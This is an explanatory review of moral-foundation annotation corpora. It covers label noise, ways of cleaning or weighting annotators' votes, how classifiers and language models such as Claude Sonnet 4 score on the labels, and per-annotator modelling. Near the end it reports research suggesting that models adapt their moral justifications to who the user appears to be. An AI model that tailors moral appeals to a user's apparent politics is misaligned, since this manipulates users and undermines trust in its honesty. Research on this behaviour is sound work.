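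More examples don't help when annotators' mistakes depend on the wording. Suppose that only 10% of tweets offering prayers truly express purity, but annotators give 90% of them the label, while 80% of tweets about desecrated graves express purity and annotators make only random mistakes on them. With two-vote labels, the classifier learns an estimate of 0.90 for the prayer tweets and 0.52 for the grave tweets, so it wrongly ranks the prayer tweets as more likely to express purity. Training on more tweets labelled the same way would only reinforce this error.

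### Removing suspicious labels

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tried to improve the training data by removing its least trustworthy labels. They used two measures to find them. The first is entropy, which shows how widely the votes on a text are spread. If $P_j$ is the share of the votes that went to label $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \ln P_j$$

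Entropy is zero when every vote is for the same label. One tweet in the MFTC reports that police beat an unarmed Freddie Gray and that he died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral each got two votes, and authority and subversion got one each. The tweet's entropy is about 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.40 for eleven labels. Mokhberian and colleagues removed the texts with the highest entropy, along with all of their labels.

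Entropy is an imperfect measure of disagreement because annotators can choose several labels for one tweet. If three people all choose both harm and cheating, the entropy is 0.69. If two choose only harm and the third chooses nonmoral, it is 0.64. The audit would therefore remove the first tweet, on which everyone agreed, before the second.

The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, checks one annotator's label at a time. A language model turns every text into a vector. A program then finds the text's average distance $a$ from other texts with the same label, and its average distance $b$ from texts with the closest alternative label:

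$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If an annotator labels a tweet as degradation but it lies closer to the authority tweets than to the other degradation tweets, the coefficient $s$ is negative. The researchers removed the labels with the lowest coefficients, but could keep another annotator's label for the same tweet. A low coefficient doesn't prove that a label is wrong. If most purity tweets were about religion, a purity label on a tweet about clean food could get a low coefficient just because the subject was unusual.

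Mokhberian and colleagues applied both measures to the MFTC, the MFRC and a corpus of highlighted news articles like the one used to build the eMFD. They removed increasing shares of each corpus and trained the language model RoBERTa to predict each text's most common label. For comparison, they also removed the same shares at random.

Removing labels with low silhouette coefficients improved classification on all three corpora, but removing labels at random did not. Removing high-entropy texts clearly helped on the MFTC, helped slightly on the MFRC, and did not help on the news corpus. Many passages in the news corpus have only one highlight, so their entropy is zero even if the highlight was a mistake. The researchers plot the gains as curves but don't state their size.

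The main problem with these results is that Mokhberian and colleagues removed the suspicious labels before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clear texts and 50% of contested ones, and 30% of the texts are contested. Its accuracy is 78%. Removing half of the contested texts raises its accuracy to about 83% without changing the classifier. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it leaves the proportion of contested texts unchanged.

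The merging rule adds to the problem. When several labels tied for the most votes, Mokhberian and colleagues chose one at random. The Freddie Gray tweet has a four-way tie, so even a perfect classifier would have only a one-in-four chance of matching its label. Removing such tweets raises the score whether or not the classifier improves.

A fairer test would clean only the training labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* did this with two collections of texts labelled for emotions. It used a language model to find and correct unreasonable labels, then trained a smaller classifier on the corrected data.

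| Labels | F1, GoEmotions | F1, SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Corrected in the whole collection | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Corrected in the training set only | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Suspicious examples removed from the training set only | 0.652 | 0.679 |

Correcting or removing emotion labels in the training data did not improve scores when the test labels stayed the same. The researchers conclude that correction should happen throughout the annotation process. The original test labels also contain mistakes, so the lower scores don't prove that the corrected labels were worse. But they suggest that much of the gain measured on a cleaned test set may come from the changes to the test labels. Moral labels might behave differently from emotion labels.

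Cleaning can also remove a point of view if it discards the labels of particular groups, as Mokhberian and colleagues warn it might. They suggest taking a balanced share of labels from each group or prioritizing minorities' labels.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly, without needing a set of correct answers. For a yes-or-no label, one can fit it as follows:

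1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority votes.
2. Use them to estimate the base rate, and how often each annotator catches true cases and wrongly marks others.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each text carries the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $v_j$ is annotator $j$'s vote, then

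$$P(\text{purity} \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{purity})$$

The program does the same calculation for "not purity" and scales the two results so that they add up to 1. With the rates from the worked example, a comment with one vote out of three has a 12% chance of expressing purity. With two votes the chance is 83%, and with three it is 99%.

If all the annotators are equally reliable, this model and a majority vote choose the same labels here. If they aren't, a lone vote can carry more weight. Suppose one annotator, who catches 90% of purity comments and wrongly marks only 1% of the others, votes yes, while two ordinary annotators vote no. The probability that it is a purity comment is then about 45% instead of 12%.

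Skorski and Landowska fitted a version of this model to the MFTC, the MFRC and the eMFD highlights. They added a weak initial assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without an assumption like this, the model would fit the votes equally well if every true answer were reversed and every annotator were usually wrong.

The model assesses annotators by comparing their votes on the same texts, but some groups of MFTC annotators have no tweets in common. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that one can't estimate annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty on a common scale for the whole corpus.

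Suppose one group reads only election tweets and labels 20% of them as authority, while another reads only #MeToo tweets and labels 10%. The election tweets may contain more appeals to authority, or the first group may use the label more freely. The labels can't show which explanation is right unless both groups have labeled some of the same tweets.

Skorski and Landowska's model assumes one base rate for the whole corpus, so it can mistake a difference between topics for a difference between annotators. The base rate also changes how to interpret a vote. With the error rates from the example, a text with a lone vote for purity has a 3% chance of expressing it in a topic where 1% of texts do, and a 31% chance in a topic where 15% do. If every annotator labeled a shared sample from each topic, the groups would be comparable.

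The eMFD highlights overlap even less, with about 1.3 annotations per piece of text, so most pieces reveal little about any annotator's reliability.

A more serious problem is that the model treats reasonable disagreement as error. If most annotators read prayer as care and a few consistently read it as purity, the model will conclude that the few wrongly mark purity and give their purity votes less weight on every text, including those about desecrated graves. *Humans Hallucinate Too* warns that reliability weighting can marginalise unusual but consistent views in this way. The same objection applies to Skorski and Landowska's estimate that annotators miss about half of the true cases, because some of those apparent misses may come from people with a narrower idea of what counts as a moral appeal.

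### Keeping the split of votes

Researchers can also train on soft labels, which keep the split of votes. If two of three annotators mark a comment as purity, its soft label is 0.67 instead of 1. The classifier gives each comment a probability $p$, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss

$$L = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

where $q$ is the soft label. The loss is smallest when $p = q$, so the classifier learns to predict how divided the annotators will be. Listing the comment three times in the training data, once with each annotator's answer, has the same effect, because the average loss is the same.

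A soft label can also be a probability from Dawid and Skene's model, which means something different from a vote share. In the worked example, a comment with one vote out of three for purity has a vote share of 0.33 but only a 12% chance of truly expressing purity. Which target is better depends on why the annotators disagreed, and the votes alone don't show that. The vote share is better if they read the comment in different but reasonable ways, while the probability is better if the lone vote was probably a slip.

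Vote shares from small groups are also rough estimates of how readers would vote. If half of all readers would see purity in a comment, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time. The soft label will then be 0 or 1, even though readers are evenly split. Soft labels don't correct shared mistakes either, since a wrong label that all three annotators choose still gets a value of 1.

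Skorski and Landowska use their probabilities to evaluate language models, not to train them, so their results don't show whether soft labels produce better classifiers. Unlike a model with a separate output for each annotator, a soft-label classifier can't predict which annotators would choose a label.

### Do merged labels confuse language models?

Merged labels can be inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose two of five annotators always label prayer as purity, the other three always label it as care, and a random three of the five label each comment. The majority label is purity only when both purity annotators are among the three, so identical prayers would be labelled purity 30% of the time and care 70% of the time, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. Under the one-vote rule, where a single annotator's vote is enough to assign a label, 90% would get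 the purity label.

In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested whether such inconsistencies make merged labels harder for language models to use. They put 45 labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the models, then asked each model to label new texts. Both the prompt and the test used either the merged labels or one annotator's labels, while the examples and their order stayed the same. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama, on the MFRC, with five annotators in two groups and 100 test comments per group.

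Chochlakis and colleagues compared each model's answers with six sets of labels, the merged set and one from each of the five annotators. The merged labels matched the answers worst for three of the six models, second worst for two and third worst for one. They conclude that merging creates noise and that researchers should model individuals instead.

Part of the gap may arise because F1 tends to be higher for common labels, and majority labels are often rarer than individual ones (3.7% against 6.8% in the worked example). The test sets were also small, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational. A smaller classifier trained in the usual way on the merged labels did better than every language model they tried, so the merged labels do contain learnable patterns. The researchers accept that merging explains only part of the language models' poor results.

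They also looked at one annotator who often chose authority when a comment merely mentioned an authority figure, comparing prompts that contained this annotator's real labels with prompts that contained shuffled ones. The real labels improved the match on authority in 11 of 12 tests, by 0.11 in F1 on average. This suggests that models can pick up a person's habit from a few dozen examples. But F1 for equality, where the researchers had noticed no such habit, also rose in 9 of the 12 tests, by 0.05 on average, which weakens the evidence.

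*Humans Hallucinate Too*, also led by Chochlakis, found a similar pattern by testing whether language models repeat a label they have just seen. On both the MFRC and an emotion corpus, the models repeated merged labels less often than individual annotators' labels. This is consistent with the idea that merging can produce combinations of labels no single reader would choose.

Nobody can recover the individual votes from a merged label. Mokhberian et al. and Chochlakis et al. therefore urge corpus builders to publish every annotator's labels, which would let other researchers use a different merging rule or avoid merging.

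## How well do classifiers and language models recognise the labels?

Classifiers trained on one corpus predict its majority labels with F1 scores between about 0.4 and 0.8, and they do much worse on another corpus. Whether large language models recognise moral foundations better than people do depends on which labels researchers count as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the purity comments on Reddit by one standard and 8% by another.

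### Results on Reddit comments

Trager and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the majority labels in the MFRC. They prompted two language models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, with either no labelled examples or five. They also fine-tuned Llama, continuing its training on labelled comments but adjusting only a small set of parameters. They fine-tuned all of BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

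The table gives the best F1 that any version of each method achieved. For comparison, it includes the F1 of a program that marks every comment.

| Label | Share of comments | Marking everything | Prompted models | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 13% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Equality | 8% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 6% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
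| Loyalty | 4% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 6% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 2% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Thin morality | 15% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

BERT did better than the other models on every label. On thin morality, the prompted models did no better than applying that label to every text. The rarity of some labels doesn't fully explain BERT's low scores, since the model did better on purity than on proportionality, which is three times as common.

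Trager and colleagues conclude that large language models still perform worse than fine-tuned models like BERT. But the two models they prompted date from 2024 and have only 8 billion parameters each, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

BERT's scores also varied with the subject of the comments. For care, F1 was 0.72 on everyday life, 0.54 on US politics and 0.43 on French politics. Care comments make up 22%, 13% and 5% of these groups, so base rates alone could produce that order. But base rates can't explain the gap for authority, where F1 was 0.51 on US politics and 0.20 on French politics, because the label is about equally common in both (8%). The French comments all name a presidential candidate, so the mention of a leader may be a poor clue to authority there.

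### Why scores fall on another corpus

Trager and colleagues also trained BERT on one corpus and tested it on the other. They first cut the MFTC down so that it had as many examples of each label as the MFRC.

| Foundation | Trained and tested on tweets | Trained on tweets, tested on Reddit | Trained on Reddit, tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
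| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The paper describes these results as encouraging because some of what BERT learns transfers. But the classifier trained on tweets lost between 37% and 59% of its F1 when applied to Reddit.

Different base rates can't be the only reason, because a change in base rate affects precision but not recall if the texts with the label are otherwise similar. Recall on care fell from 0.74 to 0.35, so the classifier missed many Reddit comments of a kind it had not learned to recognise.

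The division of fairness into equality and proportionality probably explains some of the especially large drop for fairness. When the Twitter classifier predicted fairness for a Reddit comment, Trager and colleagues counted it as predicting both equality and proportionality. If no comment carried both labels, even a perfect fairness classifier would make one wrong prediction for every right one, for an F1 of about 0.67. The other four foundations don't have this problem, but their scores are also much lower on Reddit.

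The Twitter and Reddit corpora also had different annotators and instructions, and we can't separate the effect of these differences from that of the change of platform. A classifier that had learned the Twitter guide perfectly could still mislabel a Reddit comment about an unfaithful husband, because the Reddit guide lists cheating under loyalty. Having one group label a sample from both corpora would help separate the effects.

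Reddit comments are also longer than tweets, averaging 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 19 in the data for *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. A long comment might contain one moral sentence among several unrelated to morality.

That leaves topic, which researchers can study within the MFTC, where the platform and the coding guide stay the same.

### How the useful words change with topic

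Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, trained a BERT classifier for each of the seven MFTC topics and compared the words that the classifiers relied on. They call their method Tomea, from the Greek word for "domain". It works as follows:

1. A program called SHAP estimates how much each word in a tweet contributed to a prediction. It compares the classifier's output with and without the word, alongside different combinations of the other words.
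2. Tomea adds up each word's contributions over all the tweets on a topic, and combines forms of the same word.
3. It converts the totals to standard deviations above or below the average word. A word with a score of 20 for betrayal therefore pushes the classifier towards that label far more than most words do.

Some words matter for the same label in different topics, but others don't:

| Word | Label | Scores in two topics |
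|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness | 21.9 in All Lives Matter, 27.7 in Black Lives Matter |
| treason | Betrayal | 2.6 in All Lives Matter, 24.6 in Black Lives Matter |
| brotherhood | Purity | 26.9 in All Lives Matter, 8.3 in Black Lives Matter |
| embarrassing | Degradation | −0.1 in Hurricane Sandy, 27.2 in the Baltimore protests |

"Brotherhood" is an odd clue to purity, since it sounds much more like loyalty. Only 81 of the All Lives Matter tweets have the purity label, so the classifier may have learned a chance pattern in them. The same could be true of "embarrassing", because only 28 Baltimore tweets have the degradation label.

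The words for subversion suggest a more meaningful difference. The classifier relied on "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, but on "defiance" and "encourage" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues think this is because the first group of tweets condemns subversion and the second encourages it. A classifier trained only on tweets that condemn subversion could easily fail to recognise it in tweets that encourage it.

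Tomea also measures how far apart two topics are. For one label, it takes the $n$ words that the topics share and compares their scores $a_j$ and $b_j$:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j-b_j)^2}$$

It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances for the ten virtues and vices. Across pairs of topics, this combined distance correlated at −0.79 with the F1 of a classifier trained on one topic and tested on the other. Classifiers thus tended to do better when the same words were useful in both topics.

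This correlation probably exaggerates how much the words matter. Dividing by $n$ shrinks the distance between topics that share more vocabulary. If the scores differ by the same typical amount, a pair of topics with 4,000 shared words has half the distance of a pair with 1,000. The hate-speech and Baltimore tweets also have large distances and low F1 scores partly because so few of them have moral labels. When Liscio and colleagues looked at each of those topics separately, the correlation was positive.

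The F1 scores don't strictly measure transfer to a new topic either, because each classifier trained first on the other six topics and then on tweets about the topic used to test it. A classifier that hadn't trained on that topic would probably do worse.

Liscio and colleagues also report label counts for Hurricane Sandy, where the original base rates are doubtful. They count 793 harm tweets, 451 subversion tweets and 91 degradation tweets, which fit the published agreement figures much better than the original counts do.

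### Training on several corpora

Training a classifier on several corpora might help it avoid learning the peculiarities of any one. Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one per foundation, fine-tuned from the language model RoBERTa on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from the news articles used to build the eMFD.

They report AUC instead of F1. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the label than to one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on how common the label is, which makes it better than F1 for comparing corpora. But a classifier can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the texts it marks. If 2% of comments express purity, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the others, only 14% of the comments it marks express purity.

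| Test texts | AUC |
|---|---|
| Held-out texts from all three sources | 0.83 to 0.85, by foundation |
| News sentences only | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| 115 vignettes written to violate one foundation each | 0.95 for authority, 0.75 for loyalty |
| 320 arguments from debate websites | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Moral rules of thumb (Social Chemistry) | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot answers (Moral Integrity Corpus) | 0.65 to 0.75 |

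The last four collections were not in the training data, so Mformer generalises to some new kinds of text. Its low scores on news suggest that text length isn't the main difficulty, since the news sentences are longer than the tweets but shorter than the Reddit comments. The developers suspect that the news labels caused the low scores, because they had to turn the eMFD workers' highlights into labels for whole sentences.

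They also blame noisy labels for the lower scores on the rules of thumb. One rule says people should temper honesty with compassion, especially towards family. Mformer gave this rule a high score for care, but the rule doesn't have the care label. Mformer's answer seems reasonable, but one example doesn't show how many of its other apparent errors are errors in the labels.

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on tweets, Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, training a separate classifier for each virtue and vice. The Reddit labels don't distinguish virtue from vice, so the researchers divided them using VADER, a program that rates a text's tone. Some of MoralBERT's "harm" labels therefore mean that a human annotator assigned the text to the care foundation and VADER rated its tone as negative.

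On new texts from the three platforms it was trained on, MoralBERT's average F1 was 11% to 32% higher than those of the alternatives, which included the MoralStrength dictionary and GPT-4 prompted without examples. Preniqi and colleagues then left one platform out of the training data and tested on it. They also tried domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier predicts which platform a text came from, and the training adjusts MoralBERT's representation of the text to make that prediction harder. This improved results on the unseen platform, but only to about GPT-4's level. MoralBERT's advantage on the platforms it was trained on therefore seems to come largely from learning how people had labelled texts from them.

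### Does Claude miss moral content?

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 and four other commercial models with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They counted a label as correct if at least one annotator had chosen it. The table gives the F1 on Reddit comments, then on tweets.

| Foundation | DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | Claude Sonnet 4 |
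|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.67 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| Purity | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.42 |

DeBERTa did better than Claude on every foundation when trained on the corpus it was tested on. When trained on the other corpus, its lead was smaller, and Claude did slightly better on loyalty in Reddit comments and fairness in tweets. Skórski and Landowska conclude that language models have fundamental limitations and systematically miss moral content.

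The one-vote rule accounts for some of the missed content. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 comments truly express purity, the rule labels 156 as purity. A perfect model would mark only the 50, so its recall against these labels would be 0.30, about the same as Claude's recall for purity on Reddit.

But Claude's precision was 0.35, while a perfect model's would be 0.94, so Claude also marked many comments that no annotator had marked.

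When Skórski and Landowska used a longer prompt that encouraged models to find more foundations, Claude's recall for purity in tweets rose from 0.35 to 0.58, and its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Claude had evidently been applying a stricter threshold for purity. Human annotators also have to choose how strict to be.

### The Bayesian comparison with annotators

A month later, the same two researchers, Skorski and Landowska, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Human Judgment*. They report that language models typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators and miss far less moral content than people do.

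This time they took the correct answers from their version of Dawid and Skene's model, not from a one-vote rule. They added each language model in turn as one more annotator, and then compared its estimated error rates with those of the people. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit comments:

| Foundation | Cases missed, Claude | Cases missed, average annotator | Others wrongly marked, Claude | Others wrongly marked, average annotator |
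|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5% | 42% | 15% | 5% |
| Fairness | 12% | 41% | 27% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 9% | 52% | 20% | 5% |
| Authority | 17% | 57% | 17% | 5% |
| Purity | 8% | 55% | 10% | 4% |

Skorski and Landowska rank annotators by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases they catch and the share of other texts they correctly leave unmarked. For purity, Claude scored 91% and the average annotator scored 70%. Claude scored higher than every human annotator on care, authority and purity, but there were only six.

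Balanced accuracy gives the false-positive and false-negative rates equal weight, however rare the label is. If 2% of comments express purity, wrongly labelling an extra 1% of the other comments creates 49 times as many errors as missing an extra 1% of the true cases. At this base rate, the error rates in the table would give Claude an F1 of about 0.28 and the average annotator about 0.27. For care, at a base rate of 13%, the scores would be about 0.63 and 0.59. Most of Claude's lead therefore disappears if we use F1, even if we accept the estimated true labels.

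Those estimates also depend partly on Claude's own answers. In the earlier example, a comment that one of three annotators labelled as purity has a 12% chance of expressing it. If we add a yes from a language model with Claude's error rates, the probability rises to 57%. It then looks as if the two people who said no probably missed a true case that the model found.

Human votes also influence the estimated true labels, but each person labelled only some of the texts, while the language model labelled them all. The model's influence should be largest for the eMFD highlights, most of which have only one human annotation. A cleaner test would estimate the true labels from human votes alone, leaving out each annotator's votes when assessing that annotator.

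Skorski and Landowska provide some independent evidence from posts they chose because a language model had detected much more moral content than the annotators had. An expert judged the model right in most cases. But this check covers only posts where the annotators might have missed something, and it doesn't estimate how often models detect moral content that isn't there.

Some of the published examples are also debatable. In one, a commenter asks why the owner of a missing cat hasn't called the police. Claude marked authority, explaining that the comment appeals to the police to restore order. An annotator who followed the MFTC guide's advice to be somewhat conservative could reasonably leave that label out. In another, Claude marked all five foundations in a comment about a therapist who broke a confidence.

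The language models also had less of an advantage when judging only whether a text had any moral content. Claude's balanced accuracy was 75% on tweets and 74% on Reddit comments, compared with 72% and 75% for the average annotator. Llama 4 Maverick was worse than the average annotator on both.

### How a model can beat an annotator

A model can agree with the majority label more often than an individual annotator does, even if it has no information that the group lacks. Majority voting removes many individual mistakes, and a classifier trained on majority labels can learn the patterns the annotators share without reproducing those mistakes.

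In the example with three annotators, suppose we test several newcomers against the labels that got at least two votes:

| Newcomer | F1 |
|---|---|
| A fourth annotator with the same error rates | 0.37 |
| A model that catches 80% of purity comments and wrongly marks 2% of the others | 0.54 |
| A perfect model | 0.75 |

The imperfect model scores well above the fourth annotator, and even the perfect model can't score above 0.75, because some of the majority labels are wrong. BERT's F1 of 0.51 for purity on Reddit might therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

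The comparison has to exclude the annotator's own vote from the majority vote. Otherwise, one of the original three annotators would also get 0.54, only because that person helped decide the labels.

The same calculation shows that a high score doesn't prove moral understanding, because a model can score higher by copying the annotators' mistakes than by labelling every comment correctly. If all three annotators make the mistake about prayers on the same 38 comments, a perfect model gets an F1 of 0.54. A model that marks all 50 true cases and also copies the mistake gets 0.89.

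### What about newer models?

There is little evidence about the newest language models. Skorski and Landowska also tested GPT-5 mini on the eMFD highlights, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on every foundation. *Less Is Moral* (2026) still compares its new method of detecting foundations with GPT-4o mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The published results may therefore underestimate what the best models can do now.

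Another test, *MFTCXplain*, covers tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Trager and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B had F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.44 for moral labels, even though they counted an answer as correct if it matched any of up to three labels on the tweet. They conclude that language models have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. But only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. In the other languages, the study compared the models with one person's labels, and we don't know how closely a second person would have matched them.

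Newer models have done well on the related task of making ethical judgements. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of judgements, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But the models and the people often gave different moral grounds for their judgements. The annotators' kappa was 0.76, so they also disagreed much less than annotators do when labelling moral foundations.

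### Can these corpora test alignment?

Trager and colleagues propose the MFRC as a benchmark for alignment. A score on it measures how well a model predicts the labels chosen by a few trained students, who leaned liberal. The score is useful if the model is meant to label Reddit comments as those students did.

Recognising the labels well is weak evidence that a model has good values. After training on the same corpus, DeBERTa outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on every foundation, but it can only score a text for each label. It can't give advice or refuse a harmful request, so its higher scores don't show which model would behave better.

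Tests of models' own moral judgements measure something closer to alignment. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight to the foundations that liberals favour and less to those that conservatives favour. More capable models differed more from the human average, although the study calls its results preliminary because it used few questions and responses. If more capable models are also better at recognising foundations, models' scores on the MFRC could rise as their values move further from the public's. That wouldn't necessarily be bad, since the average American's moral judgements may not be the right target.

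*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral foundations in a model's internal activations, and that models adapt their moral justifications to who the user appears to be. A model could therefore recognise loyalty reliably and still appeal to it only when talking to someone who seems conservative. Testing a model on the MFRC wouldn't reveal this, because the corpus's labels record only what a comment expresses.

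Researchers could still use the corpora to find some failures. If a model misses care in comments where every annotator saw it, we should doubt that it could follow an instruction to respect people's concerns about harm. Researchers who use the MFRC this way should report results on unanimous and contested comments separately, along with the score of an annotator whose votes didn't help decide the labels. They should also test the model on a corpus labelled by different people, which would make it harder to get a high score by learning one group's habits.

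## Can a model learn each annotator's labels separately?

A model can predict an annotator's labels better when given the annotator's identity. On the MFTC, this information raises average F1 from 0.626 to as much as 0.728. The gain shows that annotators have consistent habits, but those habits could come from their moral outlook, how they read the coding guide, or just how readily they mark a text.

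### Disagreement as information

Merging labels by majority vote discards every minority reading. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue against this in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. They recommend what they call data perspectivism, in which researchers keep annotators' different views instead of reducing them to a single "gold standard" answer. They recommend this even for tasks usually considered objective, such as medical decisions, but also discuss possible disadvantages.

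The case for learning each annotator's labels separately is strongest when the outvoted annotators know something the others don't. *Dealing with Disagreements* cites a study of aggression in gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the affected communities drew on their own experience and labeled tweets differently than graduate students did. If two students and one community member label each tweet, a majority vote discards the community member's label whenever the students agree on a different one.

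*Dealing with Disagreements*, by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, tests three ways to keep annotators' labels separate, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The "ensemble" trains a separate BERT model on each person's labels. The "multi-label" model is a single BERT with one output per annotator. The "multi-task" model also shares one BERT but gives each annotator a small classifier on top. Each person labelled only some of the posts, so training skips the missing labels.

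| Method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority labels | 0.573 | Not tested | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.535 | 0.609 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 0.569 | 0.607 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 0.595 | 0.632 | 22.3 |

The researchers got a majority label from each of the last three methods by taking a vote among the predicted annotators' labels. The ensemble did worst at predicting the majority label, probably because some of its models had few posts to learn from. The multi-task model did slightly better than the ordinary classifier, but part of its lead may come from a better cut-off for marking posts as hateful. The ordinary classifier marked too many posts as hateful (precision 0.50, recall 0.69), while the multi-task model had about 0.60 for both.

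The results for emotions in Reddit comments were weaker. The multi-task model scored higher than the ordinary classifier on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it scored higher on four of the six, but by less than 0.01 each time. Some of the original 82 annotators had never applied a particular emotion label in the training data, so their classifiers had no positive examples of it to learn from. The same problem will arise with rare moral labels, such as purity.

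### How to model 23 annotators

Ren and colleagues applied this idea to the MFTC. They treated each of its 128,418 annotations as a separate example, consisting of a tweet, an annotator and a label. For each foundation, they trained a model to predict whether that annotator would choose the virtue, the vice or neither ("absent").

The model first uses BERT to turn tweet $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ of 768 numbers. What happens next depends on the version. The simpler one, the bias-only version, computes three scores, one for each possible answer, and adds annotator $j$'s own adjustments to them:

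$$\mathbf{l}_{ij} = W\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{B}_j$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for everyone. Only $\mathbf{B}_j$ differs between annotators, and it has just three numbers, so all 23 annotators together add 69. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

Suppose a tweet offering prayers has shared scores of 1 for purity, −1 for degradation and 2 for absent. The probabilities are 26% for purity and 71% for absent, so the model predicts no label. If an annotator's adjustments are +1 for purity and −1 for absent, the scores become 2, −1 and 1. The probabilities are then 71% for purity and 26% for absent, so the model predicts that this annotator will choose purity.

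These adjustments are the same for every tweet. They can raise or lower the predicted chance that an annotator chooses purity over "absent", but they can't change which tweets are most likely to get that label. The bias-only version therefore can't represent one annotator who sees purity mainly in prayers and another who sees it mainly in clean food.

The second version can. It compresses the tweet into a vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ of 256 numbers and gives each annotator a complete set of weights:

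$$\mathbf{l}_{ij} = W_j\mathbf{z}_i + \mathbf{b}_j$$

This linear version has 771 numbers per annotator, enough to learn that someone responds differently to particular kinds of content.

The bias-only version also needs a rule to make its adjustments interpretable, because adding 1 to every annotator's purity adjustment and subtracting 1 from the shared purity score would leave every prediction unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore penalise any difference between the average adjustment and zero, so that each $\mathbf{B}_j$ describes how an annotator differs from the average one.

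The researchers tested the models with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the tweets into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. All the annotations of a tweet stayed in the same group, so a model couldn't learn one person's label for a tweet and then use it to guess another's. The same annotators appeared in the training and test sets, so the results apply to new tweets but not to new annotators.

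### The gain from knowing the annotator

The table gives the F1 on individual annotations, averaged over virtue, vice and absent.

| Foundation | BERT without annotator information | Bias-only version | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
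| Published average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

(The five bias-only figures actually average 0.666.)

These averages understate the improvement on moral labels because they include the "absent" class, which every version predicts well (F1 of at least 0.908). Without that class, the average for the ten virtues and vices rises from 0.473 to 0.530 with the bias-only version and 0.618 with the linear version.

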